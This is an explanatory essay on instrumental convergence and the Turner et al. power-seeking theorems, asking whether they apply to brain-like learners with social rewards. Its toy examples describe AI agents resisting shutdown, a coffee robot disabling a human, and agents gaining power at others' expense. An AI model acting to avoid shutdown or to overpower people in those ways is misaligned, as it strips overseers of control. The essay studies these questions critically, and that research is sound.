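# Do power-seeking theorems apply to brain-like learners with human social rewards?

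## The theorems, the learner and the question

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their present goals. Since 2019, several researchers have formalized part of this claim in power-seeking theorems, which show that in many simple model worlds, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The first theorems were about idealized agents that always make the best available choice. The human brain doesn't always do this, and neither would an AI that learned the way the brain does and, like most people, found other people's pain unpleasant and their approval rewarding. Whether the theorems apply to that kind of AI depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to understand from the dispute that the first theorem was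 meant to settle.

### The dispute over survival instincts

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example, which he explained in his 2008 lecture *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so letting this happen scores very badly by its own standard, and it will try to prevent it. More space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to get those too, with no particular concern for whoever loses them.

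The argument does not require an agent to feel fear or to be a machine. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extended it to anything that tries to accomplish something, including biological minds, committees, insect hives and bacteria. He admitted exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. If the argument covers biological minds, it covers people, so human behavior is evidence about it.

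The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one example. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can have a reason to survive, because it can then act to further that goal, even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. Filing tax returns is useful for many human purposes, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

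He was also more cautious than Omohundro about when the argument applies. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or whose competitors are as strong as they are. He also observed that much of what humans accumulate serves social ends such as status, friends and influence.

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published the sceptics' reply, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and does not supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that desire into their nervous systems. AI did not evolve this way, so it lacks that instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They added that the wish to dominate seems to correlate better with testosterone than with intelligence, and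 gave the example of orangutans, which are among the cleverest animals, though the females do not seek dominance.

This does not answer Omohundro, who had never relied on instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point in a Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in that world has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to survive once the coffee has arrived, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective. He also argued that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less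 than hardwired objectives do; otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. Zador asked who had established that attacking the human was optimal, given that humans retaliate. Russell replied that it was optimal in the world he had defined.

Russell was right about his toy world, and that one example refutes the claim that self-preservation has to be built in, but it doesn't show how many worlds and goals resemble it. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the exchange had noticed they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that the agent learns to seek it, given a particular environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective.

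In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that if an environment has certain symmetries, it is optimal under most objectives to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have those symmetries. The tendency comes from the structure of the environment, so the agent doesn't need a humanlike instinct for power. They left extending the result to learned, real-world behaviour for future work.

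The dispute continued after the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, repeated Omohundro's argument almost unchanged, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* rejects the whole thesis as a false analogy with evolved organisms, arguing that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control.

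### A robot asked to switch off

The theorems use the vocabulary of Markov decision processes (MDPs), simple mathematical models of a world in which an agent makes choices.

A household robot is standing in the hall when its owner asks it to switch itself off. A *state* is one complete situation in the model, and here there are five: in the hall, on the stairs, in the kitchen, in the garden and off. An *action* takes the robot from one state to another, with certainty or with some probability. The robot can switch off, or it can take the stairs to the kitchen or the garden and stay there indefinitely. "Off" is a *terminal state*, meaning that no action leads out of it, which is the usual way to model shutdown. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the robot does in every state.

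A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. Suppose each step in the kitchen is worth 1, each step in the garden 0.2, each step on the stairs 0, and each step in the off state 0.6. In the model, the robot keeps collecting that 0.6 at every step once it is off. A real machine collects nothing while it is off, but the number represents the value the reward function assigns to a world in which the robot is off.

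The *discount rate*, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, so an agent with γ near 1 is farsighted. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns more discounted reward. With the numbers above, switching off is worth 0.6 × γ/(1 − γ), and taking the stairs to the kitchen is worth γ²/(1 − γ), because the kitchen's rewards start one step later.

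| Discount rate | Value of switching off | Value of going to the kitchen | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Switch off |
| γ = 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.1 | Refuse |

The rewards are the same in both rows. Only the robot's patience differs.

If the robot is very farsighted, the one wasted step on the stairs hardly matters. The rewards 1, 0.6 and 0.2 can be assigned to the kitchen, the garden and the off state in six ways. In two of these the off state gets the highest reward and the robot should comply; in the other four it should refuse. Refusal is optimal more often because it lets the robot reach either the kitchen or the garden, while complying leads only to the off state. This is a small example of how "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over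 many reward functions. The robot has more power on the stairs than in the off state, for the same reason.

### A learner built like the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, worries about machines that copy the brain, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). In *Two Subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are useless, such as random twitches, and they become useful only as the animal learns. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. Its rules are innate, such as getting goosebumps when cold or recoiling from a precipice. One of its most important jobs is to send rewards to the learning subsystem. On this account, humans and squirrels have vaguely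 similar learning algorithms and grow up to do different things mainly because their rewards differ. A human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

The learning is a form of *model-based reinforcement learning*. The learner builds a model of how the world works, uses it to plan, and adjusts its plans and habits according to the rewards it receives. In this picture, an innate reward is different from a goal. A person may have the goal of getting out of debt, for example, but the steering subsystem has no concept of debt. The goal comes from innate rewards combined with everything the person has learned about money. So two learners with identical reward functions could end up wanting different things. This already makes them different from the household robot, whose reward function was also its objective.

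Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, says an AI of this type would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, which programmers could fill with whatever they liked. Some innate rewards may be necessary for intelligence to develop, and curiosity is his main candidate. He thinks the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt, love and the sense of fairness are not necessary, and cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well and seem to lack some of them. A programmer could also reward something no animal has cared about, such as a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to leave the social instincts out unless somebody works out how they function and persuades developers to include them. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he distinguished "controlled AGI" from "social-instinct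 AGI". The question here concerns the social-instinct type, which has a largely fixed set of innate rewards that includes sympathy and approval.

This account combines a hypothesis about the brain with a proposal about AI, and people doubt both. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who believe that the cortex has innate modules and does not learn from scratch. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is roughly what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. But the essay also describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Large language models do not have this design, and many researchers think that general intelligence does not require it. If they are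 right, the essay acknowledges, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Any conclusion about the learner therefore depends on someone building one.

### What would have to be shown

Suppose somebody does, but leaves out any innate drive for autonomy. The steering subsystem then doesn't make freedom of action pleasant or confinement unpleasant in themselves, and it doesn't reward survival or dominance. LeCun and Zador's argument suggests that such a learner would have no reason to care about these things. Do the theorems show that it will want to keep its options open and resist shutdown anyway?

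A learner could plausibly develop a taste for autonomy through experience, even if its reward function does not include autonomy. Byrnes describes this process for curiosity. A mature AI trying to invent a better solar cell need not find novelty rewarding in itself, because it will have learned from experience that seeking information helps it invent solar cells. This argument is not a theorem, however, and Byrnes does not think instrumental convergence is inevitable. He traces it to preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future, which leaves time to benefit from first gaining more options. Humans have preferences of this kind, but they also have preferences about other things.

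The question also combines three claims that people often confuse: that power would help the agent get what it wants, that the agent will seek power, and that it will seek enough power to do people serious harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He counts the pursuit of power as catastrophic only if its success would permanently disempower humanity. In his formulation, Bostrom makes the first two claims and presents the second as a consequence of the first. Thorstad denies that it follows. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

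In Russell's coffee world, the robot automatically pursues whatever is useful, because it has a single reward and nothing weighs against pressing the button. If it had a second reward that dropped sharply when the human came to harm, the button would be just as useful for fetching coffee, but whether the robot pressed it would depend on the size of the two rewards and the chance that the human would have interfered. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since it describes drives as tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. LeCun suggested a possible counteracting force in the Facebook exchange, where he remarked that the desire for social acceptance leads people to adopt subgoals such as not stealing. The theorems already cover reward functions that include sympathy, as a defender could point out, but they establish a result about most reward functions, which may not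 hold for the learner's.

The claim about serious harm also needs an argument about how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad notes that most people pursue money, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. The household robot's options also range widely, from asking for two more minutes to finish the washing-up to locking its owner in the cellar. The five-state model above doesn't distinguish between them, because both count as avoiding the off state.

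## How the theorem on optimal policies works

In the household robot's five-state world, refusing shutdown was optimal under four of the six ways of assigning the rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that similar majorities exist in a large class of MDPs, which can have any finite number of states and actions whose results are uncertain. They first consider what an agent can do from each state, ignoring rewards, and then ask how many reward functions would make each of those behaviors optimal.

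### Options without rewards

The paper's running example is a diagram of eight states, described here as a small building. The agent starts in a corridor with three exits. One leads straight to shutdown, a terminal state. Another leads through a doorway into a left-hand room with two positions, L1 and L2. The third leads through a different doorway into a right-hand room with positions R1 and R2. Once inside a room, the agent can step back and forth between its two positions, but it can never return to the corridor.

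The rooms differ in one respect. On the right, the agent can stay at R1 or R2 indefinitely, but on the left it can stay only at L1. If it steps to L2, it has to step back to L1 on the next move.

A *visit distribution* represents one option. It records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state if it follows a given policy π from a given state s:

f(π, s) = the sum, over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵗ × (the chance of being in each state at step t)

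An agent's discounted time always totals 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units at γ = 0.9. A policy determines how the agent divides those units among the states. An agent that has shut down has one option, which puts all 10 units in the off state. An agent at L1 has two options. It can stay, which puts all 10 units at L1, or alternate between L1 and L2, which puts about 5.26 units at L1 and 4.74 at L2. An agent at R1 has three options, because it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and remain there. The value of a policy is the time in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states. The optimal value, written V*, is the highest value that any policy achieves.

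Turner and colleagues call an option *dominated* if it is never strictly better than all the others, and their results can ignore such options. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, since the agent could stay at whichever position gives more reward. Alternating in the left-hand room is not dominated, because if L2 gives more reward than L1, being at L2 every other step is the best the agent can do.

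### POWER as an average over rewards

Philosophers have proposed many accounts of power. The one behind the formal definition treats it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so that money is a form of power and a person in handcuffs has little of it. This is why POWER averages the optimal value V* over many reward functions R. The exact definition makes two adjustments to that average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of (V*(s, γ) − R(s))

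The formula for power subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already in that state and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is an average reward per step, from the next step onwards, for an agent that acts optimally for whichever reward function it turns out to have.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent receives the off state's reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the off state has POWER 1/2. At R1, the agent can settle in the better of two positions. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so R1 has POWER 2/3.

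L1 falls in between. On its next step, the agent can again choose the better of two positions, worth 2/3 on average. On the step after that, it will be at L1 either way, because it has stayed there or had to return from L2, and the average reward at L1 is 1/2. The pattern then repeats. Because the second step in each pair is discounted by γ relative to the first, the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. For a very impatient agent, it approaches 2/3, the same as at R1, because the forced return no longer matters.

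An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much of it. Most cases of power-seeking in this sense are undramatic. For example, a robot that crosses a room without smashing a vase seeks more POWER than one that smashes it, because an intact vase can still be smashed later, but the robot can't repair a broken one. Another of the paper's results explains why irreversible steps matter so much. If two states can reach each other in a single step, and all rewards lie between b and c, then their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A farsighted agent therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can undo.

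The definition concerns one agent's options, and any other people in the model are part of the environment. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. For any given person, there is a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. An appendix gives an example in which an agent chooses between two states, each with an astronomical number of actions. In the left state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a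 fifth. The right state offers more outcomes, so it has more POWER for most reward distributions. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it would have more choice in the left state.

For agents like this, the appendix replaces the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards and a very farsighted agent, the POWER of the starting state is 1/2 when the agent knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach every outcome except the two rare ones, and 5/6 when it knows everything. An agent can therefore gain power by gaining knowledge. This version suits a brain-like learner much better than the original formula does, but the paper's theorems use the original.

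### Swapping the rewards

The ranking of off, L1 and R1 came from one particular distribution over rewards, and another distribution could give a different ranking. For example, if the off state always had reward 1 and every other state 0, the off state would have the maximum possible POWER. To show that shutdown generally offers less POWER, Turner and colleagues needed a claim that did not depend on one distribution. They based it on what happens when the rewards of different states are swapped.

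The doorway, L1 and L2 in the left-hand part of the building correspond to the doorway, R1 and R2 on the right. If we take anything the agent could do after going left and replace each state with its counterpart, we always get something the agent could do after going right. In the paper's terms, the options on the right *contain a copy* of the options on the left. The reverse is false, since an agent on the right can go to R2 and stay there, and nothing on the left corresponds to that.

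The same pairing turns any reward function into another one, in which L1 has the reward that R1 had, R1 has the reward that L1 had, and so on. Suppose that under the original rewards the best plan on the left is worth 5 and the best plan on the right is worth 3, so the agent should go left. After the swap:

- The right-hand copy of the best left-hand plan is worth 5.
- Every left-hand plan is worth what its right-hand copy used to be worth, which is at most 3.

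The agent should now go right. The same swap works for numbers other than 5 and 3, so it turns every reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better. No two of them turn into the same function, because repeating the swap restores the original. Reward functions that favour left therefore cannot outnumber those that favour right.

However, they can fall short. Suppose L2 and R2 each give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0. The swap leaves these rewards unchanged, and going right is better because the agent can stay at R2 but can be at L2 only every other step. This reward function therefore favours right without being the partner of one that favours left.

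### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "outnumber" needs a definition. The paper sorts them into groups of finite size called *orbits*. The orbit of a reward function contains every function produced by reassigning its rewards among the states. The left-right swap is one such reassignment. If the eight states of the building have eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has eight.

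Turner and colleagues describe the comparison as a vote in which each member of the orbit counts once and ties count for neither side. They write

X ≥most Y

when, in every orbit, the members for which X is strictly greater than Y are at least as numerous as those for which it is strictly smaller. The definition also covers uncertain beliefs about the reward. In that case the members of the orbit are probability distributions over reward functions, with the states' roles exchanged in the same way.

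This is a weak sense of "most", as two small orbits show. When a single state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight versions. Going right is optimal in three and going left in three others, a tie that the definition allows. Of the remaining two, one makes shutdown optimal, and the other rewards only the corridor, which the agent is leaving anyway. When two states have reward 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has 28 versions. At γ = 0.9, going right is the best choice in ten of them and going left in eight. In the other ten, the two directions are either equally good or both worse than shutdown.

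According to a footnote in the paper, some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to be the reward function someone specifies. Counting them equally is a choice, and objections to that choice matter a great deal for any particular agent.

### Counting to n/(n + 1)

The majority grows when staying on leaves the agent with many outcomes to choose from. In the simplest case, the household robot is very patient and chooses between shutdown and two alternatives, A and B. The table lists the six ways of assigning three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, to these outcomes.

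| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Swapping the utilities of shutdown and A turns each of the first two rows into a "stay on" row, and swapping those of shutdown and B turns it into a different one. There are therefore two "stay on" rows for every shutdown row, which is why the robot stays on in four of the six.

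With n alternatives to shutdown, each of the n + 1 outcomes has the highest utility in an equal share of the versions. Shutdown is therefore best in 1/(n + 1) of them, and staying on is best in n/(n + 1). Staying on is best in 90% of versions with nine alternatives and 99.9% with 999. These shares do not depend on the utilities' values, as long as they all differ.

In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues left open the general question of whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would guarantee stronger incentives than an environment with one. Where an agent simply picks one final outcome from a list, the count above shows that it would. The strength of the result depends on n, the number of alternatives that the model happens to distinguish.

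### From keeping options open to avoiding shutdown

The paper's main results apply this reasoning to behaviour over time. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state s. Call them a and b, and write F(a) and F(b) for the sets of visit distributions open to an agent that starts with each. If F(a) contains a copy of F(b), then at every discount rate from 0 to 1:

- (average POWER after a) ≥most (average POWER after b), provided that the agent cannot get back to s after taking b.
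- (probability that a is optimal) ≥most (probability that b is optimal), provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions in s, or an action with identical effects.

If action a also offers an undominated option outside the copy, then the reverse statements are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. In other words, an action that leaves the agent with all the options the other action would, and more, tends to gain POWER and to be optimal.

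Going right rather than left from the corridor meets all these conditions, but going right rather than shutting down does not, because a copy has to match step by step. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the first step on. An agent that goes right spends its first step in a doorway where it cannot stay, so none of its plans matches the timing of shutting down. This difference can change what the agent should do. In the earlier example, the household robot accepted shutdown at γ = 0.5 because refusing meant wasting a step on the stairs. The paper describes the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 needs as hard to satisfy.

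Theorem 6.13 gets around the problem by ignoring everything that happens on the way. It replaces visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. From the corridor there are six:

- all its time in the off state
- all its time at L1
- half at L1 and half at L2
- all its time at R1
- all its time at R2
- half at R1 and half at R2

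A policy is *average-optimal* if it earns the highest average reward per step in the long run. This is the limiting case γ = 1, in which a finite delay does not lower the average.

Let D and E be two sets of these long-run outcomes. The theorem has two conditions: D must contain a copy of E, and no state that appears in D or E may also appear in any other undominated long-run outcome. Then

(probability that something in D is average-optimal) ≥most (probability that something in E is average-optimal)

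and the reverse is false if D also has an undominated outcome outside the copy. The three long-run outcomes in the right-hand room contain a copy of the single outcome "off", since the agent can stay at R1 for ever just as it can stay off for ever. They also include staying at R2. So an average-optimal agent tends to prefer the right-hand room to shutdown, and the doorway no longer matters.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to one state x in which the agent could remain for ever. Here E contains only "stay in x", and D contains every other long-run outcome. If there is at least one other state where the agent could remain for ever, then

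(probability that some other outcome is average-optimal) ≥most (probability that staying in x is average-optimal)

and if there is a third such state, the reverse is false.

The corollary applies as much to a robot idling in the middle of a room as it does to shutdown. It implies that for most reward functions the robot should not stay on that exact spot forever, though it may still cross the spot and carry on. Shutdown differs because it is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. An agent whose best long-run outcome lies elsewhere must therefore never enter it, so a tendency not to *end up* in the off state is a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether.

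In the building, shutdown can be the best long-run outcome only if its reward is at least as high as those of L1, R1 and R2. When all the rewards are different, the off state has the highest of these four rewards in exactly a quarter of the orbit, so shutdown is average-optimal in at most a quarter. Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a terminal "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. They keep the game's rules fixed and vary the rewards. Most of the resulting reward functions make it average-optimal not to die at once, even though most look nothing like the game's usual score.

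The proof uses only one fact about shutdown, that the agent can never leave it. The same reasoning would apply to walking into a cupboard that locks permanently. The theorem is therefore about irreversible commitments, and it applies to shutdown because shutdown is irreversible in these models.

Optimal policies can tend to choose the action that leads to less POWER, so the theorems do more than restate the definition of POWER. In a counterexample in the paper's appendix, with uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent could do across reward functions, whereas the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal only counts how often that action is best. The two measures agree when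 two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The paper suggests that such choices are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

### When the reward function is known

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not depend on uncertainty about what an agent wants, although "most" has so far sounded like a statement that an agent with unknown goals probably wants to stay on. They also say that the results cover individual reward functions as well as distributions over them. Both claims are correct but easy to overinterpret.

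If someone knows for certain that the reward function is R, their belief puts all its probability on R. The orbit of this belief consists of equally certain beliefs in each of R's permuted versions. The theorems apply here, and they show that at least as many of those versions favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. They do not establish whether R itself favours keeping options open.

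An agent whose reward function gives 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else should shut down immediately. Corollary 6.14 still holds for this function's orbit, as it does for every orbit. Of the eight versions of the function in that orbit, only the agent's own makes shutdown strictly the best long-run outcome.

If the rewards of all the states are independent draws from the same distribution, as in the POWER example with uniform rewards, permuting the states leaves the belief unchanged. Its orbit then has a single member, so the inequality holds for the belief itself. In that case the theorems give an ordinary comparison of probabilities, in which staying on is at least as likely to be average-optimal as shutting down. Few people would hold such a belief about a machine that somebody had designed. If a person is 95% sure that the designers made shutdown attractive, the inequality may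 well hold for most beliefs in the orbit, but it can fail for that person's own belief.

The authors make a similar concession in their discussion. They argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the theorems' conditions hold. But people have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The authors add that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage bad power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design is plausible, but no theorem in the paper supports it. They also state that their results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power.

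For a learner with rewards for sympathy and approval, the orbit of its reward function includes versions that swap the reward for relieving a friend's pain with the reward for ignoring it. The theorems give those versions the same weight as the learner's actual reward function.

### Four assumptions

Using these theorems to predict a particular agent's behavior requires four assumptions, in addition to the simplifications that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can always see which one it is in.

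One condition on the environment is that the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller. For example, the options that come with staying on must contain a copy of those that come with shutdown. This is easy to arrange in a building with two rooms, but it is less obvious in a world where other people react to what the agent does. The paper notes that irregular randomness in the environment can be enough to make the matching fail.

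Another assumption is that the agent's reward function is a fair sample from its orbit, or at least that it doesn't differ from the permuted versions in a way that is relevant to power. Neither evolution nor engineers select rewards at random, so this assumption needs a defence.

The agent must also care about the distant future. Proposition 6.9 holds for every discount rate, but the result about shutdown concerns an agent with γ = 1, for which no finite delay matters. The POWER comparisons also hold at discount rates close enough to 1, because POWER changes continuously with γ. The paper leaves the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

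Finally, the agent must choose optimally, or at least in a way that would follow its rewards if they moved to different states. In the proof, when rewards are swapped between states, the agent's behaviour changes to match immediately and without error. A person who has learned over thirty years to enjoy being trusted would not adjust so quickly or exactly, and neither would a machine that had learned in the same way.

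## Whether a social world has the required symmetries

Suppose a household robot's owner asks it to switch off. The theorems support a prediction of refusal only if the futures available to the robot if it stays on include a relabelled copy of those available if it complies, with the robot's time divided in the same way. Such copies are easy to find in environments with repeated structure. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms can do in one room whatever it could do in another. Turner and colleagues argue that many standard test environments have this kind of structure. The condition can also hold when the choice is between two irreversible branches.

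### Where the matching fails

Pac-Man meets the condition only if the ghosts are predictable. The state includes each ghost's position, so if one ghost moves at random, a living player's state keeps changing whatever the player does, while a dead player stays in one state forever. Relabelling the states can't turn time spread over many states into time spent in one, so the theorem about shutdown no longer applies.

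Randomness can also change which choice is best. Suppose a very patient robot has two plans if it stays on. Under either plan, accidents spread its time evenly over 100 states, with a different 100 for each plan. Every state has an independent reward between 0 and 1. An average over 100 states is almost always close to 1/2, but the off state's single reward could fall anywhere in the range, so switching off is best about 48% of the time. If each plan ended in one settled state, switching off would be best only 33% of the time. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a follow-up post, Turner expects the theorems to almost hold in worlds that almost have the right symmetries, but gives only a rough sketch of the reasoning. A social world may not be close enough, because people are unpredictable.

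In other cases the theorem about where agents end up still holds, but the agents don't seek POWER at each step. For example, suppose a one-way street has five parking places, and the last is a scrapyard that cars never leave. At each of the others, the driver can stay or move on. If the five places have different rewards and the driver is very patient, each place is the best one in a fifth of the ways of assigning those rewards. The first place has the most POWER because all five are still within reach, but moving on from it is optimal in four-fifths of the assignments. Starting from the second place, moving on is optimal in three-quarters. Most reward functions therefore lead the driver to give up POWER, although only one in five leads all the way to the scrapyard.

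The situation is similar in the paper's counterexample, where most reward functions favor the state with less POWER. The agent can reach three final outcomes from one state but only two of those three from the other. When one of the two shared outcomes is best, going through the first state takes longer.

Timing also matters when a robot can smash a vase but not repair it. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. But swapping "intact" and "broken" throughout a reward function that favors an intact vase produces one that favors a broken vase, so no majority of reward functions favors keeping the vase whole in the long run. The robot may still smash it later.

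### Dreamland

Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem now implies that the agent will tend to go in.

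When the household robot was very patient, switching off was best in a third of the versions. If we replace the off state with 18 dream states and keep the kitchen and the garden, the best place is in Dreamland in 18 of 20 versions, or 90%. Nothing outside has changed, and the robot is as useless to its owner in Dreamland as it was when off.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by teaching their machines about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the dream states are much the same and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second possibility.

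A defender can answer part of this by pointing out that an option is something the agent can choose. A robot that has switched off might end up in a cupboard, a skip or a museum, but it can't choose which, so dividing the off state into these three adds no options. Dreamland adds options only because the robot still chooses its dreams.

The defender still has to decide how finely to divide the rest of the world. Turner's follow-up post proves that the n/(n + 1) share is a minimum whenever the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller. Doubling the options on both sides leaves this share unchanged, but adding detail to only one side changes it. A reader pointed out that the argument seems to assume a similar level of detail everywhere, since otherwise the part of the world that the modeller understands best will dominate the count. Turner agreed, and called the treatment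 of such changes in detail only the start of a theory.

The best reply is that the model should separate two states only if the agent could care about the difference. This rules out Dreamland, since few agents would care which sheep they are counting. It also leaves a reasonable argument for staying on, because most things an agent might care about are in the outside world. But the modeller now needs to know what kinds of things the agent values before counting outcomes, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require no knowledge of the agent's goals. For example, if an agent cares only whether its owner is content, the model should distinguish two outcomes in a house where a modeller might otherwise distinguish thousands.

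People's memories make the problem harder. If the owner remembers everything the robot has done, and the model includes those memories, then two routes to the same kitchen lead to different states. In the extreme case, every sequence of actions leads to its own state. If each state also has an independent reward, and the robot always has the same number of actions available, then every choice that keeps it running leaves it with the same POWER. Only permanent shutdown leaves it with less, because it can no longer act. A robot that wants its owner's approval probably cares how it got to the kitchen, because its owner will. Someone who thinks this model is too detailed has to argue that the robot doesn't care.

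### Options that depend on trust

In the five-state model, refusing to switch off doesn't change the kitchen or the garden. A real owner may respond to a refusal by no longer lending the robot the car keys, warning the neighbours or calling the manufacturer. Many of a social agent's options exist only while other people are willing to deal with it.

Suppose a very patient robot has ten ways of life open to it while its owner trusts it, from cooking to teaching the children chess. If it refuses to switch off, it loses that trust and keeps only the ones it can secure by itself. If it complies, the owner may restart it the next morning with all ten still open, or may leave it off for good. The reward for each way of life is again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

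| Ways of life the robot can secure without trust | POWER after refusing | Chance of a restart needed for complying to give more POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | Above 41% |
| 5 | 0.83 | Above 81% |
| 7 | 0.88 | Above 92% |
| 10 | 0.91 | No chance is enough |

A robot that depends heavily on its owner gains POWER by complying, even if the owner is more likely than not to leave it off. A robot that can secure all ten ways of life on its own never gains POWER by complying. The definition of POWER is the same in every row, so whether complying increases POWER depends on how people react and how much the agent needs them.

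Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favor keeping options open. Gallow doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower humanity, because doing so might leave them with fewer agents to interact with, and so fewer options.

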